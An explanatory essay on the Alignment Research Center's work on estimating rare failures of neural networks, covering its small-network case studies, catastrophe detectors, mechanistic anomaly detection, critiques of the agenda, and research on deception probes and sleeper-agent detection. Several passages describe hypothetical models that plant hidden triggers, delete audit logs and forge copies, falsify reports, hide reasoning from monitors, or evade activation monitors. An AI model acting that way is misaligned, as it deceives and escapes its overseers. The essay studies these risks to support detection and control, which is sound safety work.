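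The networks that ARC has studied most find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. They are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and update a list of hidden values:

new hidden values = max(0, W × old hidden values + V × next number)

Here W and V are weights, and the maximum applies to each value separately. After the last number, the network uses its hidden values to calculate a score for each position.

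**The 10-parameter network** reads two numbers, so it only has to find the smaller one. It makes a mistake about once in 13,000 sequences. The difference between its two scores has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where x₀ and x₁ are the inputs. The coefficients are constant within each of six regions of possible inputs. In four regions, comparing the sizes of the coefficients is enough to show that the network is always right. In the other two, it is right only to the extent that the coefficients are equal, and they differ by about one part in 2¹¹. Geometry then gives an error rate of about

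1 / (2π × 2¹¹) ≈ 1 / 13,000

which is very close to the measured rate. It took only a handful of operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of test sequences for the same precision.

ARC counts about 40 bits of surprise in this explanation. Checking the signs of the ten weights contributes 10 bits, checking whether each of four weights is larger or smaller than 1 in size adds 4, and comparing the coefficients in the four easy regions adds another 4. The near-equality in the other two regions adds about 11 bits each. ARC is fairly comfortable calling this full understanding, because training plausibly had to supply about that much optimisation to make the coefficients so nearly equal.

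The analysis also shows how to build a perfect version by hand. When both inputs are positive, one hidden value ends up as max(0, x₁ − x₀) and the other as max(0, x₀ − x₁). For the inputs 3 and 1, these are 0 and 2, which indicates that the second number is smaller.

Going through the regions one by one doesn't work for much deeper networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. The surprise would soon exceed the number of bits needed to write down all the weights, which is the most optimisation training could have applied.

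**The 32-parameter network** takes three numbers as input and is 98.5% accurate. ARC's researchers used approximate symmetries among its weights to reduce the number of regions they had to check. Their estimate took about as much computation as sampling to reach the same precision. They think they more or less fully understand the network, but they are less sure of this than they are for the smaller one. They also built a version by hand that is 99.99% accurate.

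**The 432-parameter network** has 16 hidden neurons, reads ten numbers and is 95.3% accurate. It has too many regions to check, so the researchers looked for features instead. They found that one neuron approximately stores the largest number up to the previous step, and another stores how much the latest number raised that maximum. A third approximately calculates the largest number so far minus the latest input. Two more do the same but leave one particular recent input out of the maximum. These *leave-one-out maximums* are useful for the task because the maximum falls to the second-largest number when the largest is left out.

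The researchers then built a 99% accurate network with 22 hidden neurons that calculates all ten leave-one-out maximums. Kästner and Crook regarded a similar rebuild as a severe test of an explanation. But this rebuilt network makes far fewer mistakes than the original, so it can't explain why the original is wrong nearly 5% of the time. It shows how a network could do the task, but the researchers couldn't match most of the original's neurons to parts of the rebuilt network. Most of the 11 neurons they hadn't explained have dense connections, and the researchers hadn't worked out how the errors in their approximations add up.

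ARC therefore calls the explanation incomplete. It has set an open challenge to estimate this network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does, and would consider success a major research breakthrough. The difficulty of explaining such a small network is discouraging for anyone hoping to certify a language model, since language models can easily do the same task and have millions of times as many parameters.

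### Attempts on the 432-parameter network

Two people posted partial explanations in the replies to *AlgZoo*. One approximated the values of four neurons with a formula based on the largest number so far, the second-largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. The formula explained 99.2% of the variance overall and about 95% on some subsets of the data. This person called the explanation far from complete by ARC's standards, because it left out most of the neurons and only partly explained how the weights produced the pattern.

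Martin Keane found that the network gets every answer right if he sets all the inputs except the two largest to zero. Its mistakes therefore depend on interference from the other eight numbers. Removing almost any neuron hurt its accuracy badly. He also found that the hidden values move along a spiral over time, and that the network determines a number's position from how far around the spiral those values have moved. A smaller adjustment, about a quarter of the size, helps it determine whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest.

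Someone then asked whether he could turn this into a mechanistic estimate of the accuracy, which would mean deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. He found that if he knew which neurons were active at each step, he could combine the remaining steps into a single linear calculation. But he wasn't sure he had done what was asked, and the thread doesn't contain an accuracy estimate.

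*Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the Alignment Research Center has since outperformed sampling on wide networks with random weights. Random weights are the easiest case for a method that presumes no structure. Trained networks are harder because training adds the structure that makes them useful and possibly dangerous.

### Structure that someone has hidden

If researchers search a network thoroughly and find no connection between two parts, they have some reason to treat the parts as independent. That reason is much weaker if any connection was optimised to be hard to find. Mathematicians who find no pattern in the digits of pi don't have to worry that someone hid one, but an attacker could plant a trigger in a network and disguise it. Training could also favour a deceptive model whose deception is hard to detect from its weights.

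Cryptography suggests that heuristic estimates could miss structure that someone has deliberately hidden. Most cryptographers believe that *indistinguishability obfuscation* is possible. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes this as rewriting a program so that no efficient observer could learn anything from the code beyond its input-output behaviour. If someone did this to a network's weights, studying them would reveal no more than testing the network. A heuristic estimate would still treat the parts as independent, and might give a failure rate of one in 10⁶⁵ for a network that deletes every log after receiving a secret signal.

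ARC's *no-coincidence principle* seems to help. It holds that whenever a network, or any other mathematical object, departs greatly from a sensible heuristic estimate, there is a structural reason that could correct the estimate. ARC has turned part of this idea into a precise conjecture about computation. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar, 2025) proposes certain wide random networks as a good place to study the conjecture, because their outputs are nearly independent. But even if every hidden trigger has an explanation, the principle doesn't guarantee that anyone can find it from the finished weights.

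Comparing bits of surprise with bits of optimisation gives a partial check. If an explanation's total surprise is well above the optimisation that training supplied, something probably remains unexplained. This works for the Boolean circuit, where 107 bits is clearly too many. It would be much harder for a model with seven billion weights stored at 16 bits each, which could hold up to 112 billion bits of optimisation. A 30-bit trigger would be less than a billionth of that, so the comparison would have to be almost exact to reveal it. And if the trigger never affected performance during training, an explanation of that performance wouldn't include it.

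ARC's main reply is to build the explanation while the network is training. Researchers would start with a general explanation with adjustable parameters, then tune them to minimise total surprise as the network's weights change. ARC hopes that structure is easier to recognise as it forms. Similarly, factoring a huge number may be infeasible, but someone who watched two primes being multiplied to make it already knows the factors. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that monitoring training is necessary for methods that must withstand an adversary.

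This answer is reasonable in principle, but it means a company that only downloads a finished model couldn't use the method to rule out a planted trigger. Structure may also be hard to recognise as it forms, because training changes a network through a huge number of tiny updates, and no single update has to look like someone installing a trigger. According to the same essay, ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure and using it to correct an estimate, and continued failure on simple models would be a huge red flag.

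## Estimating rare failures from the structure of a network

ARC ultimately wants to estimate the probability that a powerful model does something catastrophic. In that case, the explanation target is this probability, which may be far too small to measure by testing. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

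### Learned catastrophe detectors

Estimating this probability requires a definition of catastrophe that a program can check. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) suggests using a *catastrophe detector*, a second AI system that investigates an output and returns 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. The detector could be a team of language models that deliberate at length. It may therefore be too slow to check every output in deployment, but developers could still use it in training. If M(x) is the model's output on input x and C is the detector, the catastrophe rate over a distribution 𝒟 is

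average of C(M(x)), for x drawn from 𝒟

Developers would repeatedly adjust 𝒟 to raise this rate and adjust the model to lower it. ARC sees two main problems with the plan. A model smarter than the detector might fool it, and measuring the rate by sampling takes far too long when catastrophes are rare.

A good estimate could even cover inputs that nobody can write. For example, a model might misbehave only when a prompt contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has publicly factored. Testers can't write that prompt, but they might still find the behaviour by examining the model's structure.

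### Three conditions at one in a million

ARC illustrates the benefit of knowing the structure with a detector that returns 1 only if an output meets three conditions. Suppose each condition holds for one output in a million, and an analysis of the model shows that the three are independent. Then the catastrophe rate is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Someone who didn't know this structure would need around 10¹⁸ samples to see one catastrophe. With the structure, a million samples per condition, or three million in total, are enough for a very rough estimate, though any given condition has a 37% chance of never appearing in its million samples. With 100 million samples per condition, the estimated product would typically be off by about 17%.

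This method works only if the three conditions are independent. Suppose one input in a billion contains a secret signal that makes all three hold at once. Each condition's rate rises from 1,000 in a billion to about 1,001 in a billion, a change too small to detect in three million samples. But the catastrophe rate rises from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁹. To support the lower figure, the explanation has to rule out any shared cause more common than about one in 10¹⁸, and sampling the conditions separately can't do that.

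### The matching sampling principle

ARC judges an estimator by comparing it with random sampling. Let M_θ be the network and detector together, with parameters θ. Running it on 1/ε² random inputs and averaging the results gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of a single output. The *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that an estimator with access to a suitable explanation can always do as well. ARC's first version says that for every architecture M there is an estimator G, and for every θ there is an explanation π whose length is at most of the order of the number of parameters, such that for every ε > 0:

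1. G(θ, π, ε) runs in time O((1/ε²) × the time to run M_θ once).
2. (G(θ, π, ε) − E[M_θ(x)])² ≤ ε² × Var[M_θ(x)].
3. G is mechanistic.

Without the last condition, the principle would be almost trivial, because random sampling runs in the time allowed by condition 1 and on average achieves the accuracy required by condition 2.

ARC expects the principle to hold because something must explain any difference between a circuit's predicted and actual behavior that is too large to be chance. Suppose a circuit reads 100 random bits, and a simple calculation that treats its parts as independent gives a 50% chance that it outputs 1, but it actually does so 49% of the time. About 10,000 samples would be enough to detect this difference. Perhaps two parts of the circuit share an input. In (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃), for instance, treating the halves as independent gives 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, but the right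 answer is 1/8 because only three bits have to be 1. An explanation could point out the shared bit.

Or perhaps only the first ten bits affect the output, and by chance 49% of their 1,024 patterns give a 1. The explanation would then be that only those bits matter, and the estimator would run the circuit on all 1,024 patterns. If it could run only 512, it would assume that half of the rest give a 1, which is still slightly better than sampling.

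Matching the accuracy of sampling isn't enough for rare failures. Suppose the true failure rate is one in a million and the estimator has time for 10,000 runs. Sampling has an expected squared error of 10⁻⁶/10⁴ = 10⁻¹⁰, while always answering "zero" has a squared error of 10⁻¹². An estimator that always answers "zero" therefore satisfies the inequality on this network but is useless for certifying it. ARC expects that an estimator able to match sampling on every network would greatly outperform it on networks with a lot of structure, including trained ones. Certifying safety depends on that improvement, which the principle doesn't guarantee.

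### What counts as mechanistic

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has no formal definition of "mechanistic", only the idea of deducing a number from the network's structure. *Competing with sampling* suggests checking whether an estimator avoids random sampling. But ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* allows an estimator to choose inputs at random, provided it doesn't extrapolate from them. This rule also covers the network's parts, so if two neurons are correlated on 100 sampled inputs, the estimator can't treat them as correlated in general.

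The condition is this strict because a deceptive model, and each of its parts, could look safe on every sample. The essay looks for a way to divide the model into pieces that are simple enough to be harmless and independent enough that they can't combine to cause harm. The purpose of the condition is therefore fairly clear, but two people could still disagree about whether a particular estimator satisfies it.

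### An explanation that contains the answer

The first version of the principle also has a loophole. The explanation could just state the average output, and the estimator could copy it. The estimate would be perfect, but nobody would have learned anything about the network.

ARC closes the loophole by splitting the input into a context c and a remainder x, then asking about a context chosen at random. The explanation has to be fixed before anyone chooses the context. The accuracy condition becomes

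E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]]

If the context has 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ possible questions. An explanation of the permitted length cannot list that many answers, so it has to contain something that helps answer questions in general.

The estimator only has to be accurate on average over contexts. ARC can't require accuracy on every context, because a context could encode an arbitrary program that the explanation doesn't cover. This is a problem for certification, because an estimator can meet the condition and still be badly wrong about a rare context. Suppose each context is a customer's configuration, the average variance is 0.01, and ε² is one in 10,000. The condition then allows an average squared error of one in a million. An estimator could use up that allowance by giving a failure rate of zero for a configuration that one customer in a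 million has, and in which the agent always fails.

### Explanations that nobody can read

ARC intends these explanations for an algorithm and doesn't expect people to understand them. An explanation might be as long as the network's list of weights and just as incomprehensible. Interpretability researchers mostly look for a partial account that a person can follow, whereas ARC wants a full account in a formal language. ARC's approach therefore doesn't depend on people being able to grasp the network's concepts, but nobody could find a gap in the explanation by reading it.

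The estimator may not be able to check the explanation either. Suppose a training procedure tries many random settings of the weights and keeps the one with the most unusual average output. An observer of the training could report that the result is a fluke, but couldn't give a short proof. ARC is willing to let the estimator use such reports without verifying them. It says that requiring verification would mean multiplying the allowed running time by the number of parameters, which it doesn't expect to be feasible. A developer would therefore have to trust the process that produced the explanation.

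In the comments on *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, who had just come back to lead the organisation, described how an explanation too complex for people to read could still be useful, using a chess program as an example. People couldn't learn directly from the explanation that the program had stopped trying to win, but the estimated chance of winning would be lower in games where it had stopped, because the explanation would include whatever normally makes trying effective. For a takeover attempt, people could use the explanation to estimate how likely an investigation would be to find something horribly wrong, and that probability should rise sharply when the attempt begins. Christiano acknowledged that this wouldn't catch a takeover so complete that no investigation would detect it.

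### Rare outputs in small transformers

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tests several ways to estimate how often a trained language model gives a rare token the highest score. The models were very small transformers with one, two and four layers, and the inputs were random text of a particular kind, such as strings of hexadecimal characters. The true rates were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Wu and Hilton measured them by running each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) inputs of each kind, then allowed each estimation method the equivalent of only 65,536 runs. The measured rates are themselves noisy at the bottom of the range, since an event with a probability of one in a billion would occur only about four times in 2³² runs.

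*Importance sampling* draws inputs from an altered distribution q that makes the rare output more common, then corrects for the change by weighting each input x that produces the output by p(x)/q(x), where p is the original distribution. For example, an input that is 10,000 times as likely under q as under p gets a weight of 1/10,000. The average weight over all samples, with inputs that don't produce the output counted as 0, estimates the output's probability under p.

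*Activation extrapolation* estimates the probability of a rare output from the model's activations, without needing to find an input that produces it. The main version, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits each activation vector just before the model's last step into two uncorrelated parts, then combines the first part from one input with the second part from another. If the parts are independent, the roughly 4.3 billion combinations from 65,536 samples can be used to estimate the probability of much rarer events than the samples alone could.

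Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, but importance sampling did better than QLD. This was disappointing for ARC's approach, since QLD was the method that presumed independence. Wu and Hilton remained interested in extrapolation because importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the failure, which makes it at least as hard as searching for attacks. It would probably do badly on a trigger that nobody can find.

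Parulekar and Liu (2026) returned to the same transformers in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* and found a clearer pattern in the errors. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no input that produced the token, so its estimate was zero. QLD tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest events. One likely reason is that the two parts of an activation can be uncorrelated without being independent.

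Parulekar and Liu's own method splits a rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with simulated activations and keeps those that come closest to producing the target token. It then copies these with slight variations and raises the threshold for keeping them, repeating until some produce the token. If a tenth are kept in each of eight rounds, the estimate is 0.1⁸, or one in 100 million. The method's estimates were less biased than QLD's but varied more from token to token. Some were far too low, which Parulekar and Liu traced to the distribution they had assumed for the activations.

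The new method generally did better when underestimates and overestimates were penalized about equally, but QLD did better when underestimates were penalized much more, because it usually erred on the high side. A developer certifying a model would probably prefer QLD's type of error, but neither method gives a limit on how far below the true value an estimate could be.

Neither of them explains much about the network, either. They model the activations just before the last step, but not how the earlier layers produce them. They also fit that model to samples, which ARC's strict rule seems to forbid, though a later ARC paper apparently counts activation extrapolation as mechanistic. A real catastrophe could also be a long sequence of actions rather than a single token. Parulekar and Liu cite other 2026 work on complete responses to a fixed prompt. In that work, researchers change a model's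 activations to make harmful responses more common, then use importance sampling to estimate their original rate.

### Random half-spaces

ARC had more success with problems that involve no training. One is to estimate the chance that a random direction x meets k conditions of the form v · x ≥ 0, where each v is a random direction. Each condition confines x to one half of the space. The same calculation gives the chance that a random one-layer network outputs all zeros.

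Each condition holds half the time, so two independent conditions would both hold a quarter of the time. But if their two v's lie 60 degrees apart in a plane, both conditions hold for 120 of the 360 degrees, or a third of the time. These overlaps are much harder to add up in many dimensions, with many conditions.

ARC's algorithm approximates the combined conditions with a polynomial, adding one condition at a time and keeping only the best low-degree approximation after each step. It then calculates the final polynomial's average exactly. ARC reported that the algorithm was competitive with sampling in theory and in practice, but didn't have a solution for conditions that a learning algorithm had chosen.

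### Cumulant propagation

*Cumulant propagation* applies a similar idea to whole networks. Cumulants are numbers that summarise a distribution. The first-order ones are the averages and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Third-order and higher cumulants measure how the distribution departs from a normal distribution (a bell curve), for which they are all zero. The algorithm works through the network as follows:

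1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs. If these are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, all the other cumulants are zero.
2. At each layer, use the weights to calculate the cumulants of the weighted sums. For example, 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ has a variance of 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.
3. Approximate the activation function with a polynomial and calculate how it changes the cumulants. If z has mean 0, variance 1 and a normal distribution, max(0, z) has an average of about 0.40.
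4. Repeat until the last layer, and return the average output.

The algorithm only tracks cumulants up to some order K, since tracking all of them would take far too much computation. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) analysed how much accuracy this loses in wide MLPs with random weights. They proved that with n neurons per layer, their best version can reach a squared error of order ε² in time of order n/ε². Sampling takes time of order n²/ε², so the speedup grows with the width. The proof applies to a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation functions and sufficiently small ε, and the squared error is averaged over random choices of the weights.

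In tests with 256 neurons per layer and the usual activation function, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the version that tracked the most cumulants did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations in the main calculations, but other steps take most of the running time in the current implementation.

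The method did particularly well on rare events. Wilson Wu and colleagues estimated how often a value in the last hidden layer exceeded 3, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples. For probabilities of around one in 570,000, the typical error was under 30%, whereas sampling with the same amount of computation would do worse than guessing zero. The method continued to beat the alternatives until the probabilities were nearly 100 times lower.

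This works because the low-order cumulants of a random network describe the extremes of its output fairly well. They might not do so for a network with a trigger. Suppose a value z has a normal distribution with variance 1, except that a secret signal on one input in a billion sets it to 10. The signal changes the variance by only about one part in ten million. An estimate based on the mean and variance would put the rate at which z exceeds 7 at about once in 800 billion inputs, when the true rate is about once in a billion.

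### From random networks to trained ones

ARC knows that training creates this problem. *Competing with sampling* considers a network with one very wide hidden layer, in which only the second set of weights has been trained. ARC didn't expect cumulant propagation to work there, because for some choices of those weights the important cumulants won't be the low-order ones. It had made progress on this case with another method but had not solved it.

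Wilson Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. The method worked slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because the estimates become less reliable once the weights are no longer random. They suggest treating trained weights as a structured part plus a random part, but leave the details to future work.

ARC hopes to find the structured part by building the explanation during training. The *train and explain* version of the principle makes this more precise. A training algorithm turns a random seed into weights, and an explaining algorithm turns the same seed into an explanation. The explaining algorithm can therefore reconstruct every step of training, but it must take only about as long as training did. ARC thinks avoiding catastrophe would easily justify even doubling the cost of training.

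The original principle doesn't require that the explanation can be found. Indistinguishability obfuscation could make it infeasible to find from the finished weights alone. The train and explain version avoids this problem by giving the explaining algorithm access to the training process, before anything is hidden.

The plan depends on developers training the model with ARC's method running from the start. David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, notes that a company might only be further training a base model it had built years earlier. As he understood ARC's position, this could make the plan unworkable, and the company might have to train a new model from scratch.

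### Inputs without a formula

A formula can describe the inputs to half-spaces and random MLPs, but not what customers will ask an agent to do. ARC has suggested describing inputs like these requests with a second network that turns random noise into realistic examples. The combined system then takes random noise as input, which a formula can describe. But the second network has learned from real data, so it needs an explanation too.

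*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* argues that learning about the inputs from samples is acceptable, because nature hasn't optimised them to mislead anyone. Training, however, may have optimised the model's weights in a way that misleads people. For example, if the inputs follow a normal distribution with a known variance but an unknown mean, a researcher can estimate the mean from samples and then calculate the network's average output mechanistically. With more samples, the error falls at the same rate as it would if the researcher ran each sample through the network and averaged the outputs, but it starts lower.

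This reply seems reasonable for common inputs but is less convincing for rare ones. The samples may contain no rare inputs, and then their estimated frequency depends on the assumed shape of the distribution. The reply also doesn't cover attackers, who do optimise their inputs. According to the essay, ARC has spent very little time on these problems.

### Detecting an unusual mechanism

Even a perfect estimate of how often the detector returns 1 would be misleading if the model could fool the detector. Suppose the detector checks a copy of the audit log. It would return 0 if the log was intact, but also if the model had deleted the log and forged the copy. *Mechanistic anomaly detection* aims to tell these cases apart. Researchers would first explain why the detector usually returns 0 during training, then flag any input on which it returns 0 for a different reason.

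Let A(x) be 1 when this happens and 0 otherwise. Developers would train the model to minimise the average of

max(C(M(x)), A(x))

The model would then do well only if its output looked safe for the usual reason. ARC would still need a detector robust enough that a model could fool it only on purpose. If the detector sometimes failed by accident during training, those failures could become part of the usual explanation.

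The difficulty is defining "a different reason". An agent may handle a new type of file correctly by using an unusual combination of features, and a monitor that flagged every such case would be useless. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that nobody has turned the idea into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, and its author can't explain how it would work. Some of his colleagues remain optimistic, but ARC has mostly put the work aside while it tries to explain why models perform well.

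### Matolcsi's objections

Matolcsi worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) until January 2025 and left because he doubted its plan would work. ARC has recommended his critique, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, to readers interested in the objections. His biggest worry is that some of what a network does has no explanation inside the network. If GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama", it is because people wrote those words together, and the explanation should accept this as a fact about the data. But someone could also say that a model behaves nicely when asked because that was the pattern in its training data, and accepting this would leave out any deception behind the behaviour.

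ARC hoped to avoid drawing a fixed line between these cases by giving the search for explanations a limited budget and rewarding it for explaining whatever matters most. Matolcsi doubts that anyone can define the right reward. For example, suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. A search rewarded for deeper explanations might use up its budget rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the part of the model that matters for safety.

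He sees a similar problem when a model relies on things outside itself. An explanation of why an agent succeeds may have to include why its Python interpreter works, or why the people it hires do their jobs. The best short explanation of what people do is often that they are competent and want to do it. But if we explain the agent itself only in those terms, we can't distinguish an agent that protects the logs from one that just makes them look protected.

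A catastrophe detector might help by showing which parts of the model's behaviour need explaining. Matolcsi replies that ARC had no method for working backwards from the detector to those parts. In a 2026 comment on his post, a commenter who had recently returned to ARC, apparently Christiano, said that ARC now had much clearer answers to most of these questions. The commenter wasn't sure that Matolcsi would find the answers more comforting, but said they were bolder and easier to prove wrong.

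### The odds

Christiano divides the plan into two bets. The first is a broad form of the no-coincidence principle, which holds that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. He thinks this is very likely, because physicists and mathematicians have repeatedly found surprising results, such as an algorithm that works far more often than expected, and in his view they have eventually explained essentially all of them. Matolcsi is less sure. He points to the Hadamard conjecture, a claim about square grids filled with +1s and −1s. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true, but ARC's researchers couldn't find a simple argument for it.

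The second bet is that explaining a phenomenon isn't much harder than finding it. Mathematicians have found and explained thousands of phenomena by hand. Christiano hopes that gradient descent, which finds a network's behaviour during training, could also find the explanation, though he puts the chance of this below 50%. The comparison with mathematics is suggestive, but a developer has to explain whichever model training produces and can't choose the problem as mathematicians can.

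Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. Matolcsi puts the chance close to zero. Christiano thinks the work is still worthwhile because success would greatly reduce the risk of an AI takeover, and because he sees a 20–30% chance that existing methods will stop working before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years might lower the takeover risk from 20% to 19.6%. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks ARC has a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

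## Explanations in terms of goals, beliefs and deception

Even if ARC succeeds, its explanations may be too detailed for anyone to read. A developer might prefer an answer to a simpler question, such as whether the agent is trying to deceive people. If the agent falsely reports that a log is intact, it could be lying or mistaken, depending on what it believes and wants. It is unclear how much of the network someone would have to explain to tell the difference.

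### Marr's three levels

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which someone can explain a system that processes information:

- *Computational*: what the system calculates, and why.
- *Algorithmic*: which representations and steps it uses.
- *Implementational*: how its physical parts carry out those steps.

For example, a mechanical cash register and an electronic one both add up prices, but the first uses gear wheels that stand for decimal digits and the second uses transistors that stand for binary digits. They match at the computational level and differ at the algorithmic and implementational levels. In a neural network, features and circuits belong to the algorithmic level, and the chips belong to the implementational level. The weights are also implementational in a sense, but they determine the algorithm too.

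"The agent is trying to deceive its developer" is a top-level claim. It describes the agent's aim but not how the network pursues it.

### Whether the top level is enough

Many facts about an agent's circuits seem irrelevant to a safety claim about its aims. Two agents trained from different random seeds could both be honest even if their circuits had little in common. Philosophers use the term *multiple realisability* for cases like this, where many different mechanisms can produce the same high-level state. A full account of one agent's circuits would include much detail that could change without making the agent less honest.

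In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in saying that a system has a belief to the extent that people can predict its behaviour by treating it as an agent with that belief. This definition doesn't mention circuits. People can often guess an agent's beliefs, desires or actions if they know the other two. For example, a dog that wants food and believes there is a sausage on the table will probably go to the table.

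They find this much harder with language models. Biologists can safely assume that an animal wants food, safety and a mate, but nobody has a similar list for a language model, so its beliefs and its desires are both unknown. Its beliefs can also change with the prompt. When they told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very difficult to make it stop saying so. Asking it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. They think the first prompt changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case its false answers weren't lies.

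Multiple realisability also supplies the main argument against staying at the top level. If deception can come from several mechanisms, a detector built around one of them can miss the rest. With two mechanisms, A and B,

P(caught | deception) = P(A | deception) × P(caught | A) + P(B | deception) × P(caught | B)

Suppose a detector catches 99% of deception that involves A and none that involves B. It will score 99% on a test set containing only A, but will catch only 49.5% of deception in deployment if half involves A and half involves B. Training the model to avoid setting off the detector could make this worse, because deception that involves B isn't penalized.

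Bailey and colleagues found that networks are flexible enough to produce harmful text while their activations look harmless to monitors, including probes and sparse autoencoders. They searched for inputs that had this effect. The monitors caught almost none of these inputs, which still produced harmful text over 90% of the time. When the defender repeatedly retrained a monitor on every previous attack, the attacker still evaded it more than 70 times. This attacker could directly adjust the numbers that represent the prompt, which someone typing text can't do, but training can also adjust a model's internals.

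Different instances of deception might not share a mechanism. Smith and colleagues compare them to a chess program's discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line for another. The program might arrive at each of these moves separately through its search for good moves, and so have no feature for discovered attacks that a probe could find.

They also find it encouraging that current models seem to need to write out their reasoning to carry out a complicated deception, because a monitor that reads this reasoning can catch many different plans. This could change if models learn to do more without writing, to write in code, or to reason in a form that people can't read.

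A top-level account could therefore settle the claim, but only with an argument that every process that could produce deception involves something the detector reads. Causal abstraction gives one way to state such an argument, by requiring the effects of interventions on the network to match those of interventions on the account of its goals. The argument might need much less than a full account of the circuits, but it needs some facts about them.

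### Reflexes and strategies

A detector also needs a definition of deception. Smith and colleagues borrow a scale from research on animals. A stick insect deceives predators with its body and can't stop doing so. A dog may whine at the door as if it needs the toilet because whining has previously got it into the garden. A poker player bluffs to make an opponent believe something false. They are mainly concerned with this last kind, *strategic deception*, because ordinary testing and training can deal with much of the other kinds.

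To tell a habit from a strategy, researchers can change what the target seems to believe. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who is obviously sceptical, the whining is probably a habit. Researchers could tell the agent that the developer has already seen the deletion. An agent that lied to hide the deletion would then have less reason to keep lying, while a trained reflex would probably persist.

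The distinction affects how much some impressive results are worth. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic probed "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports that simple probes separated the triggered state from the normal one with an AUROC above 0.99. The researchers built the probes from general contrasting pairs of prompts, without using the trigger or the bad behaviour. This is encouraging for anyone looking for a planted trigger, but it may not apply to a model that works out for itself when to lie, because the sleeper agents may have been acting by reflex.

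### Deception probes

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained linear probes to detect strategic deception directly. In one test, the model plays a trading bot called Alpha, which receives an inside tip that company policy forbids it to trade on. If the bot trades anyway, its boss asks whether it had inside information, giving it an opportunity to lie. Smith and colleagues object that the prompt gives the model an elaborate character to play. The model may be treating the prompt as a request for a story about a dishonest trader, in which case it isn't trying to mislead anyone.

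*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) tested probes on falsehoods that are easier to check. The researchers trained the probes on pairs of examples in which a model was told to present the same fact honestly in one and dishonestly in the other. On maths problems with known answers, the probes separated correct answers from deliberately wrong ones fairly well in the larger models, with an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) above 0.75, but failed in the smaller models. When the researchers then prompted models to give fake answers to harmful requests, the probes flagged over 99% of the fakes and under 5% of ordinary responses.

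*AgentDecept* (2026) found a larger gap between a probe's average performance across thresholds and its detection rate when false alarms are kept rare. The probe for falsified reports had an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set to fire on 2% of neutral turns, it detected 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification. At 1%, it detected only 18.9%.

An agent's run can have many turns, so false alarms accumulate. If they are independent, an honest run of 20 turns sets off the probe with probability

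1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

If one run in 1,000 contains falsification, a million runs would produce about 568 correct alarms and 330,000 false ones. No alarm occurs in 43% of the falsified runs and 67% of the honest ones, so the absence of an alarm reduces the odds of falsification by only about a third.

Gemini produced the runs in the study, but the researchers fed the transcripts to another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model's activations. The probe therefore detected that GLM-4.7-Flash represented something suspicious in the transcripts. This could be useful for auditing transcripts, but it can't show what Gemini believed, which limits the study as evidence about intent.

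### A deception direction that fires on fiction

Suppose researchers find a direction that is active when a model lies, and label it "deception". They then discover that it is also active when the model writes a short story about a con man. The direction could represent the subject of the text, the falsehood of a statement or an intention to mislead the reader. All three may be present in the examples used to find it, but they come apart in other cases:

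| Case | Text is about deception | Statement the model represents as false | Aim to mislead the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes a con man's speech for a novelist | Yes | Yes | No |
| It summarises a news report about fraud | Yes | No | No |
| It falsely tells the developer that a log is intact, to hide the deletion | Perhaps not | Yes | Yes |
| It tells the developer the same thing because it confused two files | No | No | No |
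| It hides the deletion by mentioning only true facts | No | No | Yes |

A direction that fires on the first two cases but not the last probably tracks the subject. To support the developer's claim, a direction has to fire on only the third and fifth cases. Even then, the pattern could have other explanations, because the table covers only five cases.

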